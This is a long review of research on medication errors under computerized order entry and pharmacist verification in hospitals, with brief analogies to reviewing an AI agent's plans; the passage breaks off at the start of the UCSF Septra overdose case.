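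The researchers didn't choose the study's wards at random, and Hospital A picked its ward partly because a senior clinician there was willing to lead the change. Hospital B kept orders for insulin, the blood thinner warfarin and chemotherapy on paper, so the results provide little evidence about structured ordering of some especially dangerous drugs. Its doctors had used the software for only 10 to 16 weeks, which may be too short. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a randomized trial at a children's hospital, found that errors had not fallen after 70 days but were 36% lower after a year.

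### Did structure help with anything besides missing information?

The Sydney results suggest that structured order entry prevents incomplete orders far better than it prevents bad judgment. *Prescribing errors in children* (2023), a more recent study, reports a similar pattern. Errors fell from 78 to 25 per 100 prescriptions after order entry, but errors in choosing the drug or the dose did not fall significantly. The reviewers found 203 dose-selection errors both before and after the change, though doctors wrote somewhat more prescriptions afterwards.

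The review by Nuckols and colleagues complicates this conclusion. They left out incomplete and illegible orders wherever a study reported them separately, and the remaining errors still fell by about half. Automatic checks (decision support) don't seem to explain the drop. Four of the studies they reviewed, including one by Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005) in a London intensive care unit, tested order entry with no decision support. Errors fell by 49% in those four studies and by 56% in the studies with decision support, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

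So structure probably prevents some errors besides missing information. These are most likely slips, such as writing the wrong strength, which a ready-made order makes harder. A menu can prevent slips without changing what the doctor wanted to prescribe. Westbrook and colleagues count both slips and bad decisions as clinical errors, so even a real fall in clinical errors wouldn't prove that doctors were choosing better treatments.

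Hospitals gained most by replacing handwriting, but language models already produce legible text. Required fields in an agent's plan should still help, because ordinary software can then reject a step like "send the figures to the team" if it has no address. However, the agent's planner is more likely to fill every field and get one wrong, for example by entering the company-wide mailing list as the address. The hospital evidence gives little reason to expect structure alone to prevent that.

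## What new errors did order entry create?

Order entry also made some errors easier to commit. Westbrook and colleagues found that the software's design had contributed to about a third of the errors in doctors' orders on the Sydney wards that switched to it. Most such errors are capture errors, in which the order is legible and usually complete, but either it isn't what the doctor wanted or a misleading screen led the doctor to want the wrong thing.

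### Tracing an error back to the screen

In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) studied the users of a commercial order entry system that a 750-bed American teaching hospital had run since 1997. They held 32 long interviews and five focus groups, followed doctors and nurses at work, and watched pharmacists review orders. Then they surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of those who regularly ordered drugs on the system.

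They found 22 ways in which the software could lead to a medication error. Ten arose because staff had to piece together information from many screens and several computer systems. The other 12 arose where the software's rules conflicted with how people worked.

This is good evidence of how errors happen but much weaker evidence of how often they happen. The survey covered only ten of the 22 risks and relied on doctors' memories of the previous three months, so its percentages describe risky situations, not confirmed errors or injuries. Koppel and colleagues had no paper-based ordering to compare with, and they note that many of the same errors happened on paper.

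In *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation*, Raban, Merchant and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of 1,696 prescribing errors that pharmacists had found in the records of a children's hospital in Sydney. For each error, two pharmacists looked up how the doctor had built the order, including whether it came from a ready-made template and what weight the dose calculator had used. They could then place the same order in a test copy of the software to see which options appeared next to the chosen one and what the system filled in if the doctor pressed Enter.

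They classed 526 of the errors as technology-related (their term for system-related), and about a quarter of those had more than one mechanism. They left out errors that the software merely failed to prevent. When the two pharmacists independently judged a sample of 231 errors, they agreed fairly well on which ones the software had helped cause (a kappa score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). When they disagreed, it was often because one had read the record more closely than the other. In one case, a child's dose was wrong because the doctor had accurately copied an out-of-date weight from the emergency department's notes. The mistake looked like a typing error in the order form, but it could just as easily have happened on paper.

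The effort is worthwhile because the same wrong order can need different fixes depending on the cause. Suppose a doctor orders a patch of the painkiller fentanyl at the wrong strength. A shorter menu might help if the doctor clicked the wrong line, but not if the software filled in the strength and the doctor left it unchanged.

### The neighbouring item and the unwanted default

A doctor who writes a drug's name by hand has to think of the name, but one who uses a menu can order a different drug, perhaps for a different condition, by clicking one line too low. Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020), in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed at a large English hospital, and 18 of them mentioned picking the wrong item from a list. Some added that the software suggested a drug after the first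 few letters, which made it easy to accept the wrong one, and that touch screens made the problem worse.

Alshahrani and colleagues cite a case in which a wrong menu choice produced an order for the opioid diamorphine at 70 times the required dose. A pharmacist or a dose limit might catch an error that large, but if the prescriber selects a neighbouring drug at its usual dose, the dose won't reveal the mistake. In Boston, staff caught wrong doses about twice as often as other ordering errors, so menus may be shifting errors toward kinds that people are worse at noticing.

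Defaults cause errors even when the doctor clicks where they meant to. One doctor at the English hospital described a patient who took a 10 mg tablet of the muscle relaxant baclofen once a day. The patient had difficulty swallowing, so staff changed the order to a liquid, and the software reset it to 5 mg three times a day. The daily dose rose by half, although nobody had decided to raise it. The staff meant to change only the form of the drug and had no particular reason to recheck a dose that had been correct.

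Doctors can also mistake stock information for dosing advice. At the hospital Koppel and colleagues studied, the ordering screen listed doses according to what the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy bought 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors took that to be the usual or lowest effective dose. In the survey, 73% said they had used the display in the previous three months to work out a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed.

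A confirmation screen might expose a misplaced click, but it won't help a doctor who believes that 10 mg is the usual dose.

### The wrong patient

A senior doctor described a wrong-patient order to Alshahrani and colleagues. The doctor was working in one patient's record when a nurse reported that another patient's heart rate had reached 200. The doctor ordered a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, but the order went into the first patient's record, which was still open.

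Several features of the system that Koppel and colleagues studied made it likely that doctors would enter orders for the wrong patient. The system listed patients alphabetically in small type, rather than by room or medical team, so similar names appeared together. Some screens didn't show the patient's name. Doctors could also use a terminal where a colleague was still logged in and mistakenly enter orders for the colleague's patient. Of the doctors surveyed, 55% had found it hard to tell which patient they were ordering for at some time in the previous three months, and 23% said it happened at least a few times a week.

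Doctors can also order for the wrong patient on paper, by picking up the wrong chart, but Raban and colleagues consider the error more likely on a computer, where a list of patients is always a click away. Prescribers at the English hospital also pointed out that they could now order drugs without going to see the patient, which removes a reminder of who the order is for.

A wrong-patient order is difficult to catch later because it can be otherwise correct. The dose is normal, and the wristband matches the record at the bedside. To catch the error, someone has to question why this patient needs the drug. Often the doctor notices, cancels the order and enters it again for the right patient. Researchers later used this pattern to count wrong-patient orders.

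### Orders that another screen hides

In the system that Koppel and colleagues studied, doctors could need up to 20 screens to see everything one patient was taking. Changing a dose usually took two steps, ordering the new dose and cancelling the old one. If a doctor forgot the second step or never found the old order, both stayed active, and the patient might receive the same drug on two schedules, every six hours and every eight. 51% of the doctors had been at least several hours late in cancelling a drug because they couldn't see the full list.

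Using paper and computer side by side has a similar effect. At the children's hospital in Sydney, some complex prescriptions stayed on paper, and doctors were supposed to enter a placeholder in the software to show that the paper order existed. Raban and colleagues found duplicate orders that arose when somebody used the placeholder incorrectly, and a few that arose even when it was used correctly.

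Hidden information can lead to a missing drug as well as a doubled one. In the American hospital, antibiotic orders usually expired after three days unless a doctor renewed them. The reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, which doctors missed because they ordered on the computer. Most of them (83%) had seen an unintended gap in a patient's antibiotics within three months. Sometimes the gap continued because nobody could tell whether a colleague had stopped the drug on purpose.

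AHRQ PSNet's *Unexpected Drawbacks of Electronic Order Sets* describes a death in which screen layout may have played a part. The patient was low in both potassium and magnesium, two deficiencies that often occur together. The hospital's old paper form had listed treatments for both, with check-boxes. When the hospital moved to computers, it gave each mineral its own screen to avoid clutter. The doctors ordered potassium, but nobody recognized that the patient needed magnesium too, and the patient died. The paper form had served as a reminder to consider both minerals, probably not by design, and the people who split it up may not have known they were removing that reminder.

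### Intentions that don't fit the form

Order forms work best for common orders. At the hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied, doctors had to use a different part of the software to order drugs that weren't on the hospital's standard list. One patient's order for such a drug, needed to prevent organ rejection, never reached the pharmacy or appeared among the patient's other medicines, and the staff overlooked it for six days. Of the doctors surveyed, 92% had had trouble in the previous three months specifying a drug or ordering one that was off the list.

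Order entry could also cause timing errors. An intern entering the evening's orders would request a drug for "tomorrow" at 7 a.m. If the intern reached the computer after midnight, "tomorrow" meant a day later than intended, and the patient waited an extra 24 hours.

Loosening the order form brings back the omissions it was meant to prevent. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2014) examined 534 orders for high-risk drugs at a Korean hospital that had used order entry since 1996. More than half of the orders (286) contained an error, and 94% of the errors were missing information, most often the route. The software evidently let doctors submit orders with blanks. Nurses handled about 94% of the errors correctly by following the unit's written protocol. They did worse when the dose was ambiguous rather than missing, and eight unclear orders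 for the diuretic furosemide ended in overdoses.

In 60% of cases where a nurse gave the right treatment despite a faulty order, the chart recorded what the doctor had ordered instead of what the nurse had done. Anyone auditing those charts would have missed both the error and the correction.

Designers of an AI agent's plan format face the same choice between strict and loose forms. If a manager wants the sales figures sent only after a colleague has approved them, but the format has no place for a condition, the planner may leave out the approval requirement. The reviewer would then see a plan that looks complete but isn't what the manager asked for. Free text could hold the condition, but it would be harder for ordinary software to check.

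### One bad screen at Brigham and Women's

The clearest measurement of the effect of a single design fault comes from a study at Brigham and Women's, published in 1999. Bates, Teich and colleagues followed three medical units for seven to ten weeks in each of four years, one before order entry and three after, with more automatic checks each time.

| Events per 1,000 patient-days | Before | First period | Second period | Third period |
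|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medication errors except missed doses | 142 | 51.2 | 74.0 | 26.6 |
| Potential ADEs that were caught | 15.8 | 31.3 | 59.4 | 0.5 |
| Potential ADEs that nobody caught | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All ADEs | 14.7 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 9.6 |

The number of potential adverse drug events (ADEs) that were caught nearly quadrupled by the second period and then fell almost to zero. Errors in ordering potassium chloride, a common treatment for low potassium that is dangerous in overdose, caused the rise. Kaushal and Bates (2001), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, blame the structure of the ordering screen for these errors. Doctors made 77 dose errors with the drug in the first period, 101 in the second, and none after the hospital revised the screen.

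In the second period, one drug accounted for 101 of the 132 errors on these units. Without it, the error rate would have been about 17 per 1,000 patient-days instead of 74. Kaushal and Bates say the hospital fixed the fault easily, but it lasted long enough to affect two different years of the study. It may have lasted because staff kept catching the errors. Uncaught potential ADEs continued to fall, and injuries didn't rise.

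Staff intercepted 27 of 35 potential ADEs (77%) before order entry was introduced and 106 of 107 (99%) in the second period. The improvement came largely from a screen that kept producing the same recognizable error, so the interception rate alone would have given a very flattering picture. A high rate can mean that a check is good or that an earlier step is producing errors that are easy to catch.

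The study had no comparison wards, and the hospital improved other parts of the software between periods, so the fall in other errors could have several causes. Potassium errors disappeared, a more specific change that is hard to explain except by the new screen. But dose errors with all other drugs rose from 13 in the second period to 40 in the third.

### The first 70 days

When a hospital installs order entry, its staff have to learn new software and new routines at the same time. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* reports the trial at a children's hospital where errors fell only after a year. The trial covered 35,260 medication orders and also measured how dangerous the errors were in the meantime. The hospital was apparently the one where Raban and colleagues traced errors to the software.

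The researchers used a stepped-wedge design. Every ward starts on paper, and groups of wards (eight in this trial) switch to the software in random order until all of them have it. For most of the rollout, some wards are on paper while others have switched, so the researchers can compare them over the same weeks and also compare each ward with its own past. If the hospital hires more pharmacists during the trial, both kinds of ward benefit and the comparison remains fair. In a simple before-and-after study, that improvement would look like an effect of the software. The design also suits hospitals that have already decided to install a system everywhere, because every ward eventually gets it.

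| Change from paper | First 70 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| All clinical errors | +5% (could be chance) | −36% |
| Potential ADEs | +62% | −7% (could be chance) |
| Wrong dose | +22% | −21% |
| Wrong route | +65% | −56% |
| Duplicate treatment | +82% | +48% |

A potential ADE here means an ordering error that could have caused harm needing treatment, or worse. In the early weeks, the number of clinical errors hardly changed, but more of them were dangerous.

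The team also held 122 short interviews with doctors and nurses during the rollout. In the first weeks, staff complained of inexperience, an awkward system, and having to use paper and computer together. All of them had completed compulsory training, but it evidently hadn't prepared them to use the software on a busy ward. By six months, many of those complaints had gone, and staff more often said the system made care safer. They had also begun to mention new errors, such as picking the wrong item from a menu.

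Duplicate orders are the exception to the general improvement after a year. That fits the explanation Koppel and colleagues gave, since practice makes people faster at using a menu but doesn't help them see an order on a screen they haven't opened. In the earlier Sydney study, duplicates fell most at the hospital whose software warned about them, which suggests that preventing them depends more on software design than on training.

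The results for potential ADEs are more discouraging. After a year, doctors made a third fewer errors than they had on paper, but about as many dangerous ones, so most of the improvement must have been in errors that would have done little harm.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Potential ADEs rose by 33% in the first 70 days before adjustment for the date, the children's ages and differences between wards, and by 62% after it. The same adjustment reduced the rise in all errors from 21% to 5%. The early increase in dangerous errors is probably real, but the 62% figure is imprecise. The one-year result is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial because no ward was still using paper by then, which left only an ordinary before-and-after comparison.

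The trial found no clear increase in injuries. Reviewers linked 14 errors on paper and 26 in the first 70 days to harm, but doctors wrote many more orders in the second group, so the rates were close, at 1.45 and 1.55 per 1,000 orders. With so few cases, the trial could easily have missed a moderate change in either direction. Staff may also have been catching more errors. The share of errors with a sign in the record that someone had noticed them rose from 9% on paper to 15% in the first 70 days, though a computer may preserve such signs better than a paper chart.

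### Did order entry change how many children died?

Two studies measured mortality before and after American children's hospitals introduced order entry. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, found that mortality rose at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that mortality fell at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford.

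| | Pittsburgh | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 97,495 discharges, excluding obstetrics |
| Time before order entry | 13 months | Nearly 7 years |
| Time after | 5 months | 18 months |
| Deaths before | 2.80% of patients | 1.01 per 100 discharges |
| Deaths after | 6.57% of patients | 0.72 per 100 discharges |
| Adjusted result | 3.28 times the odds of death | 20% lower mortality (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 40%) |

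In Pittsburgh, the suspected cause was delay, as Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, explained in Relias Media's *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*. Writing an order by hand took seconds, but entering one for a child arriving in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. While the pharmacist was working on one order, the system locked the record, so a doctor whose patient suddenly got worse couldn't enter another. Before the change, a nurse could go straight to the drug cabinet and prepare what the doctor asked for, but afterwards the nurse had to wait for the order to go through the system. If Carcillo is right, the time spent recording and checking orders could have led to these children's deaths even though every order was correct.

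The study can't establish that order entry caused the increase in deaths. Han and colleagues say so themselves in warnings quoted by MDedge, adding that their patients were an unusual group and the follow-up was brief. There were 36 deaths after the change, and five months can't cover every season, though illnesses that put children in intensive care are more common at some times of year. The hospital had also installed the software everywhere within six days and changed other working routines at the same time. Even if the increase was real, it may reflect a rushed introduction more than a lasting effect of order entry. About half of the follow-up fell within the first 70 days, when the Sydney trial found more dangerous errors.

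Stanford's result has different weaknesses. Its comparison period began in 2001, and the care of sick children could have improved in many ways over seven years. The confidence interval runs from almost no benefit to a very large one. The hospital also introduced electronic nursing records together with order entry. According to California Healthline's *CPOE Leads to Drop in Patient Mortality, California Study Finds*, the researchers accepted that changes in staffing and workflow may have contributed too. Their estimate of 36 fewer deaths in 18 months therefore reflects the combined effect of everything that changed at the hospital.

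Both hospitals bought their systems from Cerner, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*, so the choice of vendor doesn't explain the difference. But Stanford's system went live five years after Pittsburgh's, and its managers could learn from the hospitals that had gone first. Another children's hospital also learned from earlier adopters. Its staff prepared groups of orders in advance to save time, kept a way of getting drugs outside the system in an emergency, and urged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation*. Deaths in its intensive care unit didn't change over the following 13 months.

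Most of the other studies don't find a clear effect on deaths either. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome of critically ill adult patients* reports no significant change within a year, and *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* reports none in an emergency department. The pooled 12% reduction in intensive care deaths is more favourable. Order entry probably has a small effect on deaths in most hospitals, but introducing it badly could do serious harm where patients need drugs within minutes.

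In Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues' *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (2006), seven specialists judged the Pittsburgh study and the one that found no change "almost non-comparable" because the hospitals had introduced their systems so differently. They thought the organization around the software often mattered more than the software itself. A review of electronic prescribing for children, *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, offers some support for this view. None of the three studies that found harm described involving staff in planning the system, and two of the three hospitals used software that nobody had adapted for children. This evidence is only suggestive, because three studies are very few and a hospital may have consulted its staff without mentioning it in the paper.

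## What does the pharmacist's check catch, and what does it miss?

A clear and complete order can still be wrong, and in most American hospitals the pharmacist is the first person with a duty to question it. Researchers know a fair amount about the orders that pharmacists stop but much less about the wrong orders they approve, because unnoticed errors usually leave no trace.

### What the pharmacist can compare

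The pharmacist checks the dose, route, frequency and duration of each order against the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other drugs, according to Shermock and colleagues. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a usual dose can build up to a harmful level in a patient whose kidneys are failing. Weight matters most for children, whose doses often depend on it.

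Pharmacists can catch some errors only by combining several facts. *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors* (Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues, 2021) describes a 95-year-old woman who came to the hospital with rectal bleeding. She took the blood thinner warfarin at home, and her doctors started a second one, heparin. A pharmacist advised against the heparin because she had no urgent need for it and it could worsen her bleeding.

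The record seldom includes the doctor's reason for choosing a drug or what the patient said at the bedside. *The impact of interventions by pharmacists* (Loustalot, Berdot and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from the Georges-Pompidou hospital in Paris. One doctor wrote "do not give" on an order for the blood-pressure drug perindopril, but meant that nurses should withhold it only if the patient's pressure was low. In six other cases, pharmacists objected to orders that looked life-threatening, and the doctors refused to change them because the patients weren't actually allergic to the drug.

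Sometimes the record is incomplete. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Time to Order Resolution* (Watkins, Aguero and Jaecks, 2018) looked at antibiotic orders for patients with a recorded allergy at a Philadelphia hospital. The record described the allergy for only 71% of the orders, and the others typically took 21 minutes longer to resolve.

Someone who checks an agent's plan can have the same problem. If the manager asked for the finance team but the plan uses the company-wide mailing list, a reviewer who sees only the plan can't detect the mistake, because the list is a valid address.

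### The orders that pharmacists stopped

Cabri and colleagues had pharmacists at 11 American hospitals, eight of them academic centers, record the prescribing errors they caught during verification over six weeks in early 2019. The researchers trained the staff to use the same 14 error categories and counted a catch only if the doctor accepted the pharmacist's advice. They excluded errors that pharmacists prevented on ward rounds or noticed later while monitoring a patient.

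The pharmacists recorded 7,187 errors. The median hospital had 39 per 1,000 patient-days, but the rates ranged from 4 to 87.

| Error type (selected) | Errors caught | Judged serious or life-threatening |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, rate or frequency | 2,298 (32%) | 47% |
| Duplicate treatment | 1,431 (20%) | 35% |
| Wrong timing | 960 (13%) | 60% |
| Wrong drug | 428 (6%) | 47% |
| Incomplete order | 278 (4%) | 28% |
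| Drug unsuitable for the patient's illness | 275 (4%) | 79% |
| Allergy | 87 (1%) | 83% |
| Wrong patient | 48 (1%) | 54% |
| All 14 types | 7,187 | 49% |

One of the life-threatening errors involved long-acting insulin. The doctor meant to reduce the dose from 18 units to 16, but the new order was for 16 units per kilogram of body weight, or 984 units in total. Anyone familiar with insulin would probably question that number. The low count of wrong-patient orders might mean that such errors are rare or that pharmacists seldom recognize them.

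Two pharmacists at each hospital judged how much harm each error could have done. A physician then reviewed all the life-threatening ratings and a sample of the serious ones. The pharmacists rated 80% of errors serious or worse at one hospital and 4% at another. The hospitals covered different wards, which may explain some of the gap, but the raters probably also applied different standards.

An error that could have been serious is also far from certain to cause an injury. To estimate savings, Cabri and colleagues assumed that 2.6% of the serious and life-threatening errors would have led to a costly adverse drug event. That rate, which the study didn't measure, implies about 92 injuries prevented among 3,524 such errors.

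The study suggests that pharmacists catch far more than the 12% share of interceptions in the 1993 Boston count would imply. But it can't be used to calculate a catch rate, the share of all errors, including missed ones, that pharmacists caught. The hospital with 87 catches per 1,000 patient-days may have had sharper pharmacists, more careless doctors, or staff who filled in the form more diligently. Recording was voluntary, so a busy pharmacist could fix an order without documenting it.

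Measuring errors by what the pharmacist catches can badly distort a study's result. Dean Franklin, Birch and colleagues (2009), in *Methodological variability in detecting prescribing errors when evaluating computerised physician order entry*, searched for errors on a British surgical ward in four ways, before and after the ward adopted order entry. The ward pharmacist found 36% of the known errors before the change and 24% afterwards. Going by the pharmacist's records alone, order entry halved the risk of an error, but reviewers who read the charts afterwards found a reduction of only 12%.

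### Ninety-two reported misses in Houston

Gorbach and colleagues (2015) counted the errors that pharmacists made during verification at a large medical center in Houston. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (2015) gives the main results. In one year, 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders, and staff reported 92 errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. About 71 of these errors reached a patient without causing harm, and about two caused harm. Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, called the process "remarkably safe".

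The reports can't support that conclusion, because they came from a voluntary system. A miss is counted only if someone notices the error, realizes that a pharmacist should have stopped it, and takes the time to report a colleague or themselves. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) measured how rarely staff notice and report errors at two Sydney hospitals. Auditors found 539 prescribing errors that were likely to harm patients. Staff had noticed 118 of them and reported about seven. The researchers also watched nurses make errors in 2,043 doses, none of which led to a report. In a psychiatric hospital, *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* found 2,194 errors among 31 patients. Staff had reported nine for the same patients.

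If Houston's staff reported errors as rarely as Sydney's staff reported the important ones, the 92 reports would represent about 7,000 errors. The two studies counted different kinds of error, so this isn't a reliable estimate, but the true number is probably much higher than 92.

The workload results are more useful, provided staff reported a similar share of errors on quiet and busy shifts. Gorbach and colleagues found 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders each, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above 400. The workload doubles between the midpoints of the two lower ranges, from 150 orders to 300, but errors more than triple, so each order probably carries more risk on a busier shift. Above 400 orders, errors rise by only about another third, which the extra orders alone could explain.

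Workload may not be the only cause, because error rates were also higher on evening shifts and weekdays. The pharmacists' experience made no significant difference, according to *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, which reports the same data.

### Pharmacists tested on known errors

Researchers can measure a catch rate directly by giving pharmacists orders that contain known errors. *A simulation study of the interception of prescribing errors by clinical pharmacists* (Caruba, Boussadi and colleagues, 2015) tested five pharmacists from one department on the same 100 real prescriptions, which contained 908 drug orders. A committee of five other pharmacists found 51 errors in them. The best of the tested pharmacists caught 29 of these (57%) and the worst caught 10 (20%). Each also questioned between about 11 and 62 orders that the committee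 considered correct. Almost half of the errors involved laboratory results, such as signs of kidney failure, so a pharmacist had to look beyond the order to find them.

*Pharmacist recognition of and adherence to medication-use policies and safety practices* (Saad, Sweet and colleagues, 2007) tested 25 pharmacists on 50 invented orders. The pharmacists recognized 67% of the safety problems but 99% of the orders for drugs that weren't on the hospital's standard list. A pharmacist can check the list for a definite answer but usually needs judgment to recognize a safety problem. The two most common obstacles to responding correctly were being unsure whose job it was and believing the problem was unimportant.

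In both studies the pharmacists were taking a test, and other experts, who may also have missed errors, decided what was correct. Still, the evidence from real wards doesn't suggest that simulations underestimate pharmacists. In Sydney, staff of all professions together noticed only 22% of the errors likely to cause harm. In the later trial at a children's hospital, the records showed that someone had noticed only 17% of ordering errors, even a year after the switch to order entry.

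The pharmacist's check also comes too early to catch errors in giving the drug, which made up half of the potentially harmful errors at one children's hospital, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Prevention of pediatric medication errors by hospital pharmacists*.

### Advising and blocking in Shanghai

Noticing an error doesn't help if the order goes ahead anyway. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders. Software there compares each outpatient prescription with a set of rules before the pharmacy fills it. In 2024 the software flagged 123,914 of the 2,559,342 prescriptions the hospital handled. Only 33% of those flagged were intercepted, meaning the hospital never issued them in that form.

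The software had three levels of review, and the outcome depended heavily on the level.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 517 (1%) |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 37,039 (54%) |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 3,321 (97%) |

Reminders had almost no effect. Asking for a reason was a weak barrier too, since 97% of the prescriptions with a written reason went ahead. When a pharmacist was online, these prescriptions went to the pharmacist, and the software released any that got no response within 30 seconds. Pharmacists received only 1,384, about 1% of those flagged, and did not respond in time to 295. They disapproved 220, but the hospital still issued 81 of these, mostly because the doctor rejected the advice. Designers of agents could easily copy the 30-second rule,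 and their plan check would then approve any plan the reviewer was too busy to read.

The table makes blocking look better than the study can show. A mandatory block should stop nearly every prescription it flags, so a 97% interception rate doesn't show that the blocked prescriptions were wrong. Tang and colleagues had no independent judgment of which prescriptions were errors, so they couldn't count the false alarms or the errors that the rules missed. The hospital also set the alert level by type of problem. Most dose problems triggered warnings, while drugs that didn't match the diagnosis usually triggered only reminders. Doctors may have ignored the reminders because they could, or because many of those prescriptions were reasonable.

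A block is therefore no better than its rule, and people stop tolerating bad rules even when the check only advises. At the Paris hospital, doctors had the incorrectly configured dose alerts turned off because the warnings were irrelevant. Pharmacists also dismiss alerts out of habit. In *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, they gave "Clinician Reviewed" as the reason for 89% of overrides and explained only 1.2% of their overrides of severe drug-interaction alerts.

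A rule in checking software used in Shanghai passed overdoses of the nasal spray mometasone for children because it read the dose differently from the ordering software. The ordering software filled in a default dose of "2", meaning two sprays in each nostril. That is the adult dose, and children aged 3 to 11 should get half as much. The checking software read "2" as the total for both nostrils, which is correct for a child. Pharmacists worked out the mismatch and changed the rule in April 2024. Flagged mometasone prescriptions rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May.

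This problem accounted for 15,113 interceptions over the year, 37% of the total. The default apparently stayed in place, because the software still flagged around 1,800 of these prescriptions each month after May. As with the potassium screen in Boston, some of the check's apparent success came from an upstream fault that kept producing the same error.

### Correcting errors that the software caused

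Pharmacists often catch errors that ordering software introduces. Loustalot and colleagues reviewed 2,141 corrections that pharmacists at the Paris hospital suggested over 13 months in 2015 and 2016. Pharmacists blamed the ordering software for 14.7% of the errors, compared with 49% in a study at the same hospital ten years earlier.

Many of the remaining software-related errors involved the wrong units. A doctor who wanted 10 mg of the heart drug bisoprolol could mistakenly order ten 5 mg tablets, because the form counted tablets. The hospital decided to make milligrams the default. Doctors also picked the wrong item from menus. In one order that was corrected, a doctor had chosen Hypnomidate, an anesthetic, instead of the sedative Hypnovel.

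Loustalot and colleagues think the share fell because staff had learned to use the software better, helped by training and by pharmacists who assisted junior doctors with orders on ward rounds. That is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because pharmacists found more errors of other kinds. The study's count also left out some software errors that nurses had already spotted, such as an order for 1 mg of an antibiotic that comes in 400 mg tablets.

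Doctors accepted 74% of the corrections, up from 23% ten years earlier, when pharmacists worked only in the pharmacy and didn't join ward rounds. How pharmacists delivered the advice also seems to have mattered, since doctors accepted 85% of corrections made in person or by phone but only 49% of those sent through the software. Pharmacists may have saved phone calls for the clearest or most urgent problems, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of problem and its possible severity. A conversation also lets the doctor supply the reason missing from the record.

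### Should simple orders skip the pharmacist?

If pharmacists make more errors when they have more orders to check, a hospital could let software release the routine ones. The pharmacist Allen Flynn argued in 2009 that reviewing nearly every order takes time from work that would help patients more. In *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system* (2024), Ojha, Anderson and colleagues tested the idea at Mayo Clinic hospitals in several states. They wrote rules for ten common drugs, including acetaminophen, laxatives and potassium chloride. Regulations didn't allow software to release the orders, so the rules ran in the background while pharmacists reviewed the same orders as usual without seeing the results.

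| | Rules would have released it | Rules would have sent it to a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approved it unchanged | 7,388 | 5,745 |
| Someone changed or stopped it during review | 105 | 166 |

The rules would have released 56% of the 13,404 orders. Someone changed or stopped 105 of those (1.4%). Most of the 105 look harmless. In 51 cases the change was to the schedule, such as moving a dose to before a meal, and 19 were duplicates where the rules would have kept one copy and the pharmacist kept the other. Ojha and colleagues found no significant safety concern. But in two cases the rules didn't account for an unconfirmed ECG result, and in another, staff stopped the order after learning that the patient wasn't taking the drug.

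The comparison treats the pharmacist as always right, which the simulations give good reason to doubt. Any wrong order that both the pharmacist and the rules passed counts among the 7,388 successes.

Pharmacists spent a median of 10 seconds on each order and passed a quarter of them in four seconds or less. Ojha and colleagues estimate that automatic release would free 28.7 hours a week, which is less than one full-time job across the whole health system, before subtracting the time needed to keep the rules up to date. Rules for more drugs would save more time, but they would be harder to write because the easiest drugs were covered first. A four-second review may be short because the order needed no more thought, in which case little is lost by skipping it, or because the pharmacist barely looked, in which case the rules could be the more thorough check.

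Freed time improves safety only if pharmacists spend it on difficult orders, and a hospital under financial pressure might cut their hours instead. A hospital could also keep the pharmacist's check and run the rules after it. ECRI's *Pharmacotherapy Alerting System Reduces Order-Verification Errors* (2013) describes a 900-bed hospital where software rechecks orders that pharmacists have verified and alerts staff to possible errors.

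The Shanghai nasal spray case is the best argument against automatic release. A faulty rule passes every wrong order of the same kind, while a tired pharmacist misses only some. Finding the fault in Shanghai took pharmacists who understood both the drug and the software, and they would be less likely to find one in orders they no longer see.

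## Why can several checks pass the same wrong order?

In 2013, a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets at once when the correct dose was one. Before he swallowed them, the order had passed two computer alerts, a pharmacist, a packing robot, a nurse and a bar-code scan. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*. Nearly every published account relies on his, so their agreement adds little confirmation. However, *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), on the hospital's own website, confirms the overdose.

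### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had a rare disorder that caused repeated infections, and at home he took one 160 mg tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. He came to the hospital for a colonoscopy, and a junior doctor ordered his usual medicines.

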